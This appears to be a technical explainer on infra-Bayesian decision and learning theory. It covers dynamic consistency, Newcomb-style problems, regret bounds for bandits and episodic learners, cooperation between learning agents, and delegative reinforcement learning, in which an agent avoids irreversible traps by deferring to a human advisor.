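Before the toss, always calling "tails" is the better of these policies. If the coin then lands heads, an agent that updates naively has no reason to prefer "tails", because either call could earn 1 or 0, depending on the world. If calling "heads" in the reverse world earned 0.1 instead of 0, the naive agent would even prefer "heads", because its worst case would be 0.1 rather than 0. Always calling "tails" would still have been the better plan before the toss, by 0.5 to 0.3. The agent would abandon that plan even though the toss provided no evidence about which world it was in.

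The remedy is for the agent to keep track of what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That adds 0.5 to its expected earnings in the copy world and 0.25 in the reverse world. After heads, calling "heads" is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the copy world and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in the reverse world. Calling "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in the copy world and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in the reverse world. The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent follows its plan. Decision theorists call this dynamic consistency.

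A credal set cannot record these extra numbers, so the theory needs a more general object. In the finite version that Aryal and colleagues use, each probability distribution μ comes with a scale λ ≥ 0 and an offset b ≥ 0. The triple (μ, λ, b) assigns the value λE<sub>μ</sub>[f] + b to a utility function f. An infradistribution is a set of these triples, and its value for f is the lowest that any of them gives. The set must also be normalised so that a constant utility of 0 has value 0 and a constant utility of 1 has value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

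When the agent makes an observation L, each triple changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

The first part keeps only the histories that fit the observation. It also preserves the probability each distribution gave that observation, which rescaling each distribution separately would erase. The second part adds the expected utility, under the agent's utility function g, from the histories that the observation rules out. A final step restores the normalisation. If the set contains a single distribution, the result is Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four slot machines, where their agent behaved identically to an ordinary Bayesian one.

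A forum post proves that this rule is dynamically consistent. Kosoy says in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the rule is equivalent to one the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described for ambiguous beliefs, although she doesn't prove the equivalence there. They expressed it as an ordering of functions, while she and Appel use convex sets. Infra-Bayesianism adds a theory of learning built around the rule. The drawback of dynamic consistency is that the new beliefs depend on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done if events had gone differently. Two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs because they want different things.

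### Newcomb's problem as a law

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the box with $1,000 is transparent and the box that may contain $1 million is opaque. Suppose the predictor is perfect. Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world, recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory, which counts only what the choice causes, recommends taking both.

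In an infra-Bayesian law for this problem, Murphy chooses the prediction. Two of the four combinations of prediction and action are contradictory, since a perfect predictor can't be wrong.

| Murphy's choice | Player takes the opaque box | Player takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Predict "opaque box only" | $1,000,000 | Contradiction |
| Predict "both" | Contradiction | $1,000 |

Appel and Kosoy originally gave the agent an infinite reward, which they called "Nirvana", for contradicting a prediction. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so it never chooses a prediction that the agent would contradict. The agent is then guaranteed a million for taking one box and a thousand for taking both, so it takes one. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (2025) replaces the infinite reward with distributions whose probabilities can add up to less than 1. The missing probability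 represents a contradiction. Gelb measures losses instead of rewards, so a contradiction adds no loss and Murphy again has no reason to choose it.

The same method handles several related puzzles. In "XOR blackmail", a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. In "counterfactual mugging", a predictor tosses a coin and asks the player for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid after heads.

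| Problem | Best policy | Main alternative | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: $1,000,000 | Both boxes: $1,000 | Takes one box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse: −$10,000 on average | Pay: −$10,990 on average | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay: $4,950 on average | Refuse: $0 | Pays |
| Both boxes transparent, million present only if the player would leave the $1,000 on seeing it | Leave the $1,000: $1,000,000 | Take both: $1,000 | May do either |

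Agents that follow evidential decision theory pay the blackmailer. They also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, as do agents that follow causal decision theory. Agents that follow functional decision theory choose whichever output of their decision procedure would be best, and they get all four problems right. Gelb sees infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that the infra-Bayesian version is defined well enough to run as code in a learning agent.

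The infra-Bayesian agent fails in the last problem because Murphy can predict that it would take both boxes and leave the million out. The agent then never sees the million, so it can't contradict the prediction, and its worst case is no better than $1,000 whatever it would have done on seeing the million. The failure disappears if the game repeats and the predictor sometimes puts the million in by mistake, because Murphy then can't keep making that prediction without the agent contradicting it. With a 1% error rate, an agent that always leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million has only about a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 rounds without contradicting the prediction.

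Gelb calls the missing condition pseudocausality. The condition fails when an agent can follow a bad policy that differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the bad policy. If a problem is pseudocausal and repeats, then as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its loss approaches the best possible. This theorem was also proved in a forum post.

Kosoy has suggested that failure in the remaining cases may be acceptable. When an agent sees something that is impossible under a hypothesis, it must discard the hypothesis in order to learn, so it can't keep following the plan that was best under it. She suspects there is an impossibility theorem behind this, but the idea is still informal. She expects the physicalist version of the theory to succeed when the transparent-box problem is repeated.

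A critic on the forum objected that the Nirvana trick achieves nothing, because it adds impossible cases and then gives them a reward that makes the agent ignore them, when one could simply exclude them. This is largely right for a single game whose rules the agent already knows. Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 and $10 in the boxes, and it made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy. But they had given it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Kosoy replied that learning is what matters. Ordinary reinforcement learners can fail to reach the best policy in repeated games of this kind, while an agent with low infra-Bayesian regret must reach it if the game is pseudocausal and the right law is among the agent's hypotheses.

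### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be absurd to plan every action around that possibility. Kosoy answers that the agent also has laws that limit the probability of a stroke. It can learn that such a law holds and plan accordingly, just as the agent with two levers could learn to stay with A. On this view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. Appel adds that hypotheses on which the agent is doomed whatever it does don't affect its choices. A meteor that might destroy everything tomorrow is harder to dismiss, because some actions would still be worthwhile today, and an agent that planned for the meteor might spend the day saying goodbye.

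The reply therefore depends on which uncertainties the designers treat as Knightian. In an example from Aryal and colleagues, this choice hurt the agent's performance. One lever gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the first lever also had a small chance of losing 1,000. Their agent treated whether the world was risky as a Knightian uncertainty.

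| Share of worlds that are risky | Median regret, infra-Bayesian | Median regret, Bayesian with correct prior | Median regret, Bayesian who expects 1% risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | Same as correct prior |

In the mostly risky setting, the cautious agent avoided a mistake that was disastrous for the misinformed Bayesian. In the mostly safe setting, each pull of the worse lever added 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. Each gave up more than half of the better lever's expected payout of 0.7 to guard against a danger present in one world in a hundred. Both Bayesian results used the greedy version, which always takes the action that currently looks best.

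Kosoy has suggested a way to decide which uncertainty to treat as Knightian. The designers would start with a prior over detailed hypotheses that favours simple ones, even if it is too hard to compute with. They would then replace each hypothesis with a law that leaves out whatever the agent lacks the resources to compute, and keep the original weights. This would limit pessimism to the missing details, but it requires a suitable prior, which the agenda doesn't yet have.

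Another response to pessimism is to keep the credal set but use a different rule. The agent could average over the set, but Kosoy told Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that this would bring back the weak guarantees of ordinary Bayesianism. The agent could instead minimise its greatest possible ordinary regret. In the example with two levers, pulling A could cost it at most 10 cents per round and pulling B could cost it 40, so it would pull A, which many people would find more sensible. In the discussion of *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the theory's developers replied that this rule works badly with learning. In worlds where actions have lasting effects, an agent may need an impractical amount of data to keep its regret low against an adversary.

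Learning may also offer a new justification for maximin. The standard axioms for decision rules, including those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, don't require that an agent be able to learn. Kosoy asked which rules would meet that requirement. One family that does gives weight t to the best case and 1 − t to the worst, where t is between 0 and 1, and maximin is the rule with t = 0. Rules that never rate a larger set of possibilities as worse also seem to meet the requirement, but she considers them uninteresting because using them amounts to assuming that the environment will favor the agent. A rule that adds the worst-case values of two different reward functions generally doesn't meet it.

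The claim that no other continuous rule survives is precise enough to count as a conjecture, but it remains an open problem. Gelb's 2025 explanation of maximin still refers readers to Kosoy's informal notes on the subject. Even a proof would not single out maximin, because it would allow every value of t. In the example with two levers, A has a value of 0.4 + 0.5t, so an agent with t above 0.2 would pull A. Justifying maximin would therefore require a further argument for setting t to zero.

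David Matolcsi's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) reports Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the original sequence of posts. With so few people able to follow the proofs, the theorems that exist only in forum posts have had little independent checking. One participant in the wider discussion doubted that the first dangerous AIs would be coherent enough for any theory of ideal agents to describe them. Kosoy guesses that real systems will at best approximate infra-Bayesian agents, but that understanding the ideal will still help people understand the approximations.

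The theory has since become easier to check. Gelb's sequence restates much of it in simpler notation, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a research paper with Appel as first author, presents part of the learning theory. The paper's algorithm forms beliefs in much the same way as logical induction, which Kosoy's work on incomplete models had generalised eight years earlier.

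## What has been proved about how well such agents learn?

The main regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents come from Kosoy's master's thesis and a later paper by Appel and Kosoy. These bounds are theorems in papers, the strongest of the four grades. The guarantees are much weaker when several agents learn at the same time.

### Bandits with unpredictable parts

Learning theorists call slot machine problems "bandits" and each lever an "arm". *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandits that are only partly predictable. In one example, a doctor chooses the doses of several drugs for a patient every month. The probability of symptom A depends on the doses and on an unknown number that differs between patients. Symptom B depends on the patient's history in ways that nobody understands.

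The simplest bandit theory assumes that each choice of doses gives every outcome a fixed probability, which is wrong for symptom B. In another standard theory, an adversary sets the rewards, but when there are infinitely many possible doses, the reward must vary with the dose in some regular way. Kosoy only requires the credal set to vary regularly with the dose. The adversary can pick a different distribution from that set every month and can base the choice on the whole history.

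The infra-Bayesian regret of a learner over N rounds, if the true law is H, is

$$N\cdot\max_{x}\min_{\zeta\in H(x)}\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[r]\;-\;\min_{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\Big]$$

where x is an arm, H(x) is its credal set, r is the reward, and ν is any behaviour of the adversary that H allows. The first term is what an agent that knew H could guarantee. The second is the least that the learner can expect.

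Kosoy proves bounds for laws with a linear structure. A finite list of unknown numbers specifies each law, which fixes certain averages exactly, such as how often symptom A appears at each dose, and leaves everything else open. Her algorithm keeps a set of laws that fit the data so far, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and repeats that law's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set. The agent is therefore pessimistic within each law but optimistic when choosing between laws. This optimism helps because the agent either gets about the reward it hoped for or learns that the law was wrong.

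The algorithm's regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt{N}+D_Z^2\,C\right)$$

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. The other quantities describe the problem:

- D<sub>Z</sub> is the number of dimensions needed to describe the possible laws.
- D<sub>W</sub> is the number of independent equations that each law imposes.
- C is the difference between the highest and lowest reward.
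- S is the sine of an angle. A law's equations cut a flat slice through the space of outcome distributions, and S measures how steeply the slice meets the edge of that space. If the angle is shallow, a small error in the equations moves the end of the slice a long way.
- R resembles the condition number of a matrix. It is large when an error about the law matters much more in some directions, or for some arms, than for others.

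The thesis also gives a version for a finite set of outcomes, with every constant written out. Suppose the doctor's patient has only symptoms A and B, one unknown number determines how the dose affects A, and the reward lies between −1 and 1. Then D<sub>Z</sub> = 2, D<sub>W</sub> = 1, C = 2, S = 1 and R is at most 8.

| Rounds | Bound on average regret per round |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 82 |
| 10 billion | 1.3 |
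| 1 trillion | 0.15 |

An agent can lose at most 2 per round in this problem, so the bound is uninformative for about the first four billion rounds. At one decision a month, that is more than 300 million years. The algorithm may learn far faster, because the constants come from a chain of worst-case estimates. Older theorems have the same weakness to a lesser degree. One that Kosoy quotes for ordinary linear bandits becomes informative after about 14 million rounds in two dimensions. Her theorem establishes that regret grows no faster than about √N, but its constants are far too loose for the quantitative risk estimates she ultimately wants.

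Regret grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of N, if there is a gap between the laws. Roughly, this means that any law that could lead the agent to choose a bad arm makes a clearly wrong prediction about that arm, so the agent discovers its mistake quickly. As N rises from a million to a trillion rounds, √N increases a thousandfold but log N only doubles.

The thesis also proves lower bounds that apply to every algorithm. Any upper bound of the same form must grow at least in proportion to D<sub>Z</sub>, at least as fast as the cube root of R, and almost as fast as the square root of 1/S. Kosoy doesn't know whether D<sub>W</sub> has to appear.

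Another lower bound, more troubling for the agenda, concerns laws that impose inequalities, such as "lever A pays at least 60% of the time", instead of fixing averages exactly. In one family of such laws with D dimensions, regret must grow at least as fast as N<sup>(D−3)/(D−1)</sup>. This is about N<sup>0.78</sup> with 10 dimensions and N<sup>0.98</sup> with 100, at which point the agent barely learns. Inequalities are a natural way to express partial knowledge, so a useful theory needs to show which kinds an agent can learn quickly.

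### Which laws can an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* provides a more general test of learnability. It adapts the "decision-estimation coefficient", which Foster, Kakade and colleagues introduced for ordinary probabilistic models in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). A good action should either earn nearly as much as possible or provide useful information. The coefficient measures how badly an agent might have to fail at both.

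Appel and Kosoy's version, for a class of laws 𝓗 and an agent whose current beliefs are M̄, is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\overline M)=\min_{p}\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[v(M)-f^{\overline M}(a)\big]\;\Big|\;\mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\overline M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

The agent chooses p, a probability distribution over actions a. An opponent then chooses μ, which gives the laws M weights that add up to at most 1. Both expectations are over actions drawn from p and laws weighted by μ. Here v(M) is the reward that the best action guarantees under M, f<sup>M̄</sup>(a) is the reward the agent expects from a, and D is the distance from the agent's prediction to the nearest distribution that M allows. The opponent tries to make the shortfall in reward large, but it can give little weight to laws that the agent's actions would easily distinguish from its current beliefs.

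Suppose the agent believes that levers A and B each pay $1 with probability 0.5. The only law in the class is that A pays with probability at least 0.9, and ε is 0.1. If the agent pulls B, it learns nothing about the law, and it expects 40 cents less than the law guarantees from A. If it pulls A, the squared distance between its prediction and the law is about 0.106. The constraint allows only 0.01, so the law can have a weight of at most 0.095, and the 40-cent shortfall counts as about 3.8 cents. The agent should pull A, because it will soon learn whether the law is false.

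To get a coefficient for the whole class, Appel and Kosoy take the largest value over all beliefs the agent could have. They then prove that their algorithm's regret after T rounds is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$$

Here β limits the total inaccuracy of the agent's beliefs, α limits how far they overestimate the reward, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. Unlike the ordinary theory, this one needs a separate limit on overestimates. For example, a true law might guarantee a reward of at least 0.7 from a lever that actually gives 0.8, while the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the law, so the law can't correct it, but the agent gets less than it predicted every time.

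The algorithm forms its beliefs through a simulated prediction market. Each law has a bettor that makes money if the law is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor makes money if the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning, which limits the errors. With a finite class of laws, β is at most the natural logarithm of 2|𝓗|/δ. If δ is 1%, this is about 12 for a thousand laws and 19 for a million, so adding more laws reduces accuracy only slightly.

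The upper and lower bounds don't quite meet. If one ignores the cost of estimation, they are as follows:

| How the coefficient shrinks | Regret the algorithm guarantees | Regret no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to ε | Order of T<sup>1/2</sup> | No result from this theorem |
| In proportion to ε<sup>1/2</sup> | Order of T<sup>3/4</sup> | Order of T<sup>1/2</sup> |
| In proportion to ε<sup>1/3</sup> | Order of T<sup>5/6</sup> | Order of T<sup>3/4</sup> |

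The bounds still show when an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can form accurate enough beliefs, its regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this.

The paper applies the theory to two kinds of problem. The first is the linear bandit from Kosoy's thesis, with finite sets of actions and outcomes. Regret now grows with D<sub>Z</sub> instead of D<sub>Z</sub><sup>2</sup>, which matches the best results for ordinary linear bandits. Kosoy had listed the gap between these two rates as an open problem a year earlier.

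The second is closer to reinforcement learning. The agent goes through T episodes of H steps each, and every episode begins in the same state. There are S states and A actions (this S is not the sine above). In each state, the law gives a credal set for the next reward and the next state. The paper proves a regret bound of

$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\right)$$

An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grows with T<sup>2/3</sup>, so the new bound is better in the long run, but it depends more heavily on the number of states, S. If the rewards are on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes better after about S<sup>7</sup>A episodes, where A is the number of actions. For a problem with ten states and four actions, that is about 40 million episodes.

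Tian and colleagues also showed that a learner's regret could grow exponentially with the length of an episode if it is measured against the best policy in hindsight. Infra-Bayesian regret can avoid this because it is measured only against the best worst-case guarantee.

### What these bounds leave out

The most important omission is computation. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* treats a complete policy for an episode as a single action. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, there are 4<sup>100</sup> policies even without randomisation, and the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem over this space and the class of laws. No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in this setting. One exists for learners that can see their opponent's moves, but this rarely helps when the "opponent" stands for everything the agent's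 model leaves out.

The two-lever experiment by Aryal and colleagues doesn't show how quickly agents learn in practice, since the agent had only one law.

The theorems are also far from covering lifelong learning. The thesis covers only bandits, which involve no planning. In the 2025 paper, actions can have lasting effects within an episode, but everything resets when the episode ends. For example, a robot that falls down the stairs starts the next episode back at the top. An agent in the open world can't count on a reset, and it faces far more states than it could list.

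Even with resets, the bounds don't account for all of the agent's long-term influence. The adversary can react to earlier episodes, so a household robot might face people who remember that it got in their way. But regret is measured against the best guarantee for a single episode, so a robot that could have gained people's cooperation over many episodes, and didn't, may have no regret.

### Two learners who are opponents

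People who remember are one example of a wider problem, which is that an agent's world usually contains other agents that also learn. Game theorists call this form of nonrealizability the "grain of truth" problem. If Alice and Bob are equally complex, neither one's prior can generally include how the other actually behaves. An infra-Bayesian Alice can instead use a law that describes only part of Bob's behaviour.

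This works best in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, Alice and Bob could each show one side of a coin. Alice wins $1 from Bob if the sides match and pays him $1 if they don't. Alice can guarantee an expected payoff of zero by tossing her coin, even if Bob knows she is doing this. If her infra-Bayesian regret is sublinear, her average payoff can't stay below zero in the long run. The same is true of Bob. Since their payoffs add up to zero, both averages must approach zero.

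Neither player needs to understand the other's reasoning, because each can treat the other as Murphy. The payoffs in simple repeated games and episodic games follow from the proved regret bounds. Kosoy also expects two such agents to reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, in zero-sum games whose state changes during play. This requires each agent to have the right law in its hypothesis class. She calls the result straightforward but doesn't write out a proof, so it is closer to a conjecture than a theorem.

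### Learning to cooperate

Most interactions aren't zero-sum. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with Alice's payoff first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Alice treats Bob as Murphy, she defects to guarantee herself at least 1. Bob reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Kosoy wants a theory in which learning agents reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. She has several ideas for how this might happen.

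The simplest case is two exact copies of an agent. If they don't randomise independently, each can learn that the other always makes the same choice. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so they cooperate. For games where the players have different roles, Kosoy proposes a "clone law", under which Murphy must predict what the agent would do in every role before it learns which role it has. The agent then maximises a weighted average of its payoffs across the roles. But representing a clone law requires keeping track of the agent's whole policy, which a model with a finite number of states can't do. The proposal is still informal, and nobody has found a natural class that contains clone laws and that an agent can learn efficiently.

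A second idea relies on players who sometimes choose a slightly worse strategy. In a "logit equilibrium", the probability of each strategy rises exponentially with its payoff. Suppose the only strategies are to always defect and to play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose also that each round counts 1% less than the one before, and that a player becomes e times as likely to choose one strategy over the other for every 0.1 of extra average payoff.

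If Bob always defects, defecting earns Alice 1 and tit-for-tat earns her 0.99, since she loses only in the first round. She therefore plays tit-for-tat about 48% of the time. Against this mixture, tit-for-tat earns Bob 1.47 and defecting earns him 1.01, so he plays tit-for-tat about 99% of the time. Constant defection is therefore not an equilibrium. Kosoy conjectures that something similar holds for repeated games in general if players are patient, make only small errors and can use strategies with enough memory, although she is unsure about some of the conjecture's conditions.

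A third approach, population games, removes most of the incentive to cooperate, because players meet random members of a large population and almost never face the same opponent twice. Kosoy argues that every steady state of such a population is approximately a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient. Whether learning leads the population to a steady state is an open question. If it does, that would help explain classical game theory, but it would also imply that everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

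### Haggling

Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which develops an idea of Kosoy's, describes how agents might come to cooperate by gradually lowering their demands. Each agent has a finite set of hypotheses about what the others will do. It considers only those that fit its experience so far, keeps the ones under which it could guarantee itself the highest payoff, and picks one of these at random according to its prior. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until it observes something the hypothesis rules out, then repeats the process.

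In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice might begin with the hypothesis that Bob always cooperates. Her best response is to defect, for a payoff of 3. Bob begins with the same hypothesis about Alice, so both defect and both hypotheses fail in the first round. Next, each might try a hypothesis in which the other always cooperates and they defect half the time, for an average payoff of 2.5. These hypotheses can't both hold either, because the payoffs add up to 5 and no outcome gives the two players more than 4 in total. Both players can get 2 by cooperating, so hypotheses that promise each of them 2 are compatible.

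They still have to start cooperating at the same time. Gabor's solution uses "password" hypotheses. One of Alice's might be that if she plays defect, cooperate, defect, then Bob will cooperate for as long as she does. Bob has similar hypotheses about Alice. Most of these are false, but if both players finish a password in the same round, both begin to cooperate and neither sees anything that contradicts their hypothesis. There are so many possible passwords that Gabor expects this to happen before the players run out.

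The result depends on the players' priors. If Alice has somewhat fewer ambitious hypotheses than Bob, she lowers her demands sooner. They might settle on a pattern in which she always cooperates and he defects a quarter of the time, which gives her 1.5 and him 2.25. If she has far fewer, both will probably end up defecting. The hypothesis that Bob might do anything is simple and can never fail, and under it she can guarantee herself at most 1.

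Gabor proves in a forum post that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, then a sufficiently patient agent gets at least about as much as that hypothesis guarantees. The theorem concerns one agent's payoff and doesn't show that two agents will cooperate. Gabor conjectures that agents find the Pareto-efficient outcome when there is only one, and that two players usually end up near such an outcome. But Kosoy, who supervised the work, wrote in a review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling* that there isn't yet a rigorous conjecture. Haggling assumes that all the players use this kind of algorithm, and the current version has no hypotheses that involve chance.

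With three players, haggling can lead to a bad outcome even if everyone follows the algorithm. In one of Gabor's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. All three begin by asking for 3. If they lower their demands at similar rates, Alice and Bob settle on 2 each, although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for everyone.

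Trying out hypotheses can also do lasting harm to an agent when other players don't forgive. A player who follows the "grim" strategy cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Against such a player, a haggling agent would probably defect in the first round and could then never get more than 1 per round. Gabor excludes such cases by assuming that under every hypothesis the agent can always return to the starting state.

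## Can an agent be guaranteed to avoid irreversible mistakes?

Most regret bounds depend on some assumption like Gabor's that an agent can always get back to where it started, because a single irreversible choice is enough to make such a bound impossible. In the discussion of her 2018 essay, Kosoy gave the example of a panel with two buttons, A and B. One sends the agent to Heaven and the other to Hell, and the agent can find out which is which only by pressing one. If it waits more than a minute, it also goes to Hell.

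Button A leads to Heaven in world X, and button B leads there in world Y. Suppose Heaven pays $1 a day for 1,000 days and Hell pays nothing.

| Policy | Regret in world X | Regret in world Y |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | $0 | $1,000 |
| Press A with probability 70%, otherwise B | $300 | $700 |
| Toss a fair coin | $500 | $500 |
| Wait | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the agent does, its regrets in the two worlds add up to at least $1,000, so it loses at least $500 in one of them, half of what it could have had. Over a million days, it loses at least $500,000. This minimum loss grows in proportion to time, so no sublinear regret bound can cover both worlds, however fast the agent's computer is or however long it deliberates.

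*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines traps by their effect on long-run value. Let Q<sup>0</sup>(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, in the limit where the distant future counts as much as the present. An action is safe if no other action in that state has a higher Q<sup>0</sup>, and a trap otherwise. The heat death of the universe is not a trap if nothing can prevent it. Losing a day's pay isn't one either, because a single day is negligible in the long run.

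Whether the panel contains a trap also depends on how we describe the uncertainty. If a fair coin inside the machine decides which button is the good one, there is only one world, in which both buttons have an expected value of $500. The agent then has no regret whichever button it presses, although it is as likely to end up in Hell as before, so low regret does not guarantee safety.

Learning theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the world has no traps or that it resets after each episode. Others judge an agent only by how well it does from wherever its past mistakes have left it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent in Hell then counts as successful, because all its remaining options are equally bad. According to Kosoy, learners designed to have low regret by this measure across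 a sufficiently broad class of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### The best gamble is hard to compute

An agent could give up on a guarantee for each world and maximise its average reward over a prior, as AIXI does. If it thought world X was 60% likely, it would press A. But in more complicated cases, finding the best policy is intractable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that even approximating it is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, even for a few deterministic hypotheses with few states each. In 2018, Kosoy only suspected that planning was intractable in such cases, and said she would welcome a proof or a refutation.

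The 3-SAT puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an agent must set n switches in turn to "true" or "false" and can't change them afterwards. There is one possible world for each condition in the puzzle, all equally likely. In each world, the agent goes to Heaven if it has satisfied that world's condition and to Hell if it hasn't. The best policy satisfies as many conditions as possible, and the agent can be certain of Heaven only if the puzzle has a solution. Any fast way to find the best policy would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Each world is simple on its own, with about two states per switch. If the agent could reset the switches, the problem would be easy, because it could satisfy one condition at a time until it reached Heaven.

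An approximation may still be possible. If each condition involves three different switches, an agent that sets every switch by tossing a coin reaches Heaven with probability 7/8. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee satisfying a share of the conditions noticeably above 7/8, even in solvable puzzles. Kosoy hopes for a similar result about planning in general. She thinks this would be much less likely if planning is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory), which she leaves as an open question.

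### Asking an advisor

People know a lot about which actions are dangerous but would find it hard to write it all down. In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), an agent learns this by occasionally letting a human advisor act in its place and observing what the advisor does and what happens next.

The advisor must be "ε-sane". Such an advisor never takes an action that is a trap, and in every state has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. The algorithm then works as follows:

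1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action according to every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it.
3. If any of those hypotheses implies that the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates.
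4. After each round, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

Suppose a machine has three levers. The first always pays 20 cents. One of the other two always pays $1, and the other shuts the machine down for good. The advisor knows which is which but is timid, and pulls the $1 lever only 5% of the time and the 20-cent lever otherwise. The agent picks a hypothesis about which lever pays $1 and would pull that lever, but under the other hypothesis the advisor would never pull it, so the agent delegates. After 20 delegations on average, it sees the advisor pull the $1 lever, and from then on it can pull that lever every time. The DRL agent ends up earning $1 per round, while the advisor, or an agent that always delegated, would average 24 cents.

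The main result is a theorem in a paper. If the agent has N hypotheses and one of them is true, its regret is less than

$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal A|\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

provided that γ is close enough to 1. Here regret is a share of the greatest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward n rounds away counts γ<sup>n</sup> times as much as one now. The agent's planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or 100 rounds if γ is 0.99. The number of actions is |𝓐|, and t̄ reflects how costly a recoverable mistake can be. C is a constant whose size the theorem doesn't specify.

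The proof relies on the agent learning from each delegation. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so watching the advisor reduces its uncertainty by at least an amount proportional to ηε. Its uncertainty starts at ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε). With the best choice of η, this bound grows as the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer makes it only about ten times larger.

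The regret bound also improves slowly, since halving it takes a horizon 16 times longer. Going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 multiplies the bound by more than a thousand, and offsetting that would take a horizon more than a trillion times longer. Even with the guarantee, the agent could fall into a trap if it discards the true hypothesis, which can happen with probability up to about ηN, and then regards a fatal action as safe. This risk approaches zero only as the horizon grows and η shrinks.

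### What the advisor has to know

The theorem covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designers must set T and η in advance for a particular horizon. All the hypotheses share the same reward function, so the agent learns which actions are safe but not what people value. The true world must also be among the hypotheses, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism was meant to remove.

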